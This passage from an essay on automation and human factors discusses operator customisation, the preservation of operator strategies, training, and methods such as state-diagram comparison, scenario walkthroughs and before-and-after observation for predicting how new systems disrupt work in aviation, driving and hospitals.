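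Researchers disagree about how much operators should be able to change their tools. Simkute and colleagues want programmers to choose when an AI makes suggestions and what it reads. The National Research Council was more cautious. Its *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommends considering automation that operators can adapt, because it can help them regulate their workload and keep up manual skills. The council wanted operators to be able to create a new display for an unusual situation, but not to have to redesign their screens often just to get the information they needed.

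The disagreement is smaller if one person can do the customisation for many. An experienced anaesthetist could design a layout when work is quiet, have colleagues check it, and save it for the whole department to open with one command. Customisation is hardest to justify when each operator must repeat it for every operation or shift.

### When preserving a strategy is the wrong aim

Some of operators' strategies are no longer worth preserving, and others depend on a false belief about how a system works. Lee and Seppelt discuss designing automation to match operators' expectations. Goodrich and Boer did this for adaptive cruise control by using the distances and closing speeds at which drivers switch from ordinary driving to emergency braking. When the car ahead brakes hard, a driver should then recognise more quickly that the system can't cope.

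But people's expectations often contain misconceptions, and automation that copies them could fail. Operators may also disagree about how a system works. Even when their expectations are correct, a more sophisticated method may perform better than the one they find natural. Designers then have to decide whether the improvement justifies using automation that operators understand less well.

Operators' strategies can also defeat the purpose of a new system, as copying wristband codes did. Scanning the real wristband after preparing the medicines would keep both the useful part of that strategy and the check.

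Designers can often preserve what a strategy achieved without preserving its steps. Beznau's crews could stop reading measurements aloud as long as they found another way to keep each other informed. Similarly, nurses can leave each other reminders without paper pages if the reminders are somewhere colleagues will see them.

Preserving old steps makes least sense when the tools change every few months, as AI coding tools do.

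### Training operators in the added tasks

Operators avoided searching for displays partly because they were poorly trained, so the NRC team recommended teaching them to manage both the plant and their displays. In a simulator, for example, an instructor could interrupt a crew with a fault and see whether they find the right display page and whether they neglect the reactor while looking for it.

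Some of the burden disappears with practice. Vu and colleagues cite a study of bus drivers using an automated system to pull in at stops. In such studies, automation can greatly increase workload at first, but the increase shrinks as people learn. Good training may also have helped the Continental pilots get comfortable with the 757 quickly. But nobody randomly assigned pilots to different courses, so other differences between the airlines could explain how quickly they adapted.

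Training is a poor remedy for a task that comes at a bad time. All the VA nurses had four hours of hands-on training in bar-code scanning, yet still skipped wristband scans. More training might have helped them judge which shortcuts were dangerous, but it could not have made the carts smaller or the wristbands easier to scan.

### Predicting disruption before a system exists

Researchers can look for added tasks before anyone builds the system. *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (Woods and Dekker, 2000) describes a pattern they can start from, which Woods later summarised. New technology creates new demands as well as new capabilities, and operators adapt to both. Their adaptations hide the difficulties from designers, who blame human error when something goes wrong. Woods therefore treats any claim about how technology will change work as a hypothesis that is often wrong.

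Designers can test such a hypothesis by simulating the work on a computer, as Kirlik did for the helicopter autopilot. Lee and Seppelt also describe a method that compares two diagrams. One shows every state the automation can be in and what moves it from one state to another, and the other shows what the operator believes those states and transitions to be. The operator is likely to be surprised wherever the diagrams differ.

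In one example, adaptive cruise control switches to standby if the car slows below a minimum speed or needs to brake harder than the system can. The diagram of the driver's understanding omits this change, so the driver still believes the system is controlling the speed. Designers could correct the mismatch with a clearer signal or better training before the car goes on sale. Researchers have found similar mismatches in real aircraft autopilots. But the method depends on knowing what operators believe, and it doesn't show when they will be too busy to notice a signal.

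Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes and have air traffic controllers intervene only in exceptional cases. Controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers learned the proposed rules and then worked through invented incidents, including a thunderstorm, a radio failure and a loss of cabin pressure. The study was part of a wider project by Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996) on predicting the effects of new air traffic technology.

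The exercise revealed a dilemma for controllers. If they intervened early, they had little evidence to justify it, created more work for themselves and reduced the traffic the airspace could handle. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might be getting worse. A computer could alert them when a measurement crossed a set limit, but Dekker and Woods found that such alerts typically came too early or too late.

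This method needs experienced people and realistic problems but no working equipment, so researchers can use it while the plans are still easy to change. It can reveal a conflict in the proposed rules, but not how often the conflict would occur or whether controllers would find a good way around it after a year of practice.

### Observing work before and after the change

Patterson and colleagues recommend watching people at work before and after a new system is introduced. The first round matters because people often don't mention the useful things they do in passing, and designers need to know about these to preserve them. For example, a hospital's list of official duties might record that nurses give and sign for medicines, but an observer would also see a doctor glance at the record by the bed, or a nurse flag a page for the next shift.

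The second round of visits should continue past the first few weeks, as Patterson's did. Early visits show which tasks cause trouble before people find ways around them, but it takes later visits to see which workarounds have become normal and whether they have removed a safeguard.

These observations are useful only if someone can still change the system, which was no longer possible when Nyssen's team evaluated the infusion device. Starting with one ward would give a hospital time to correct problems before they spread, provided its contract requires the supplier to make changes.

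Patterson's team found several risks before they had caused a known injury, which is a good reason to observe new systems in use. Nobody has shown how many injuries this prevented. To find out, researchers could introduce the same system in two groups of similar wards, but closely observe the work and correct problems in only one group. They would compare errors and workload in both. For AI tools, they would also need to repeat the observations after major updates.
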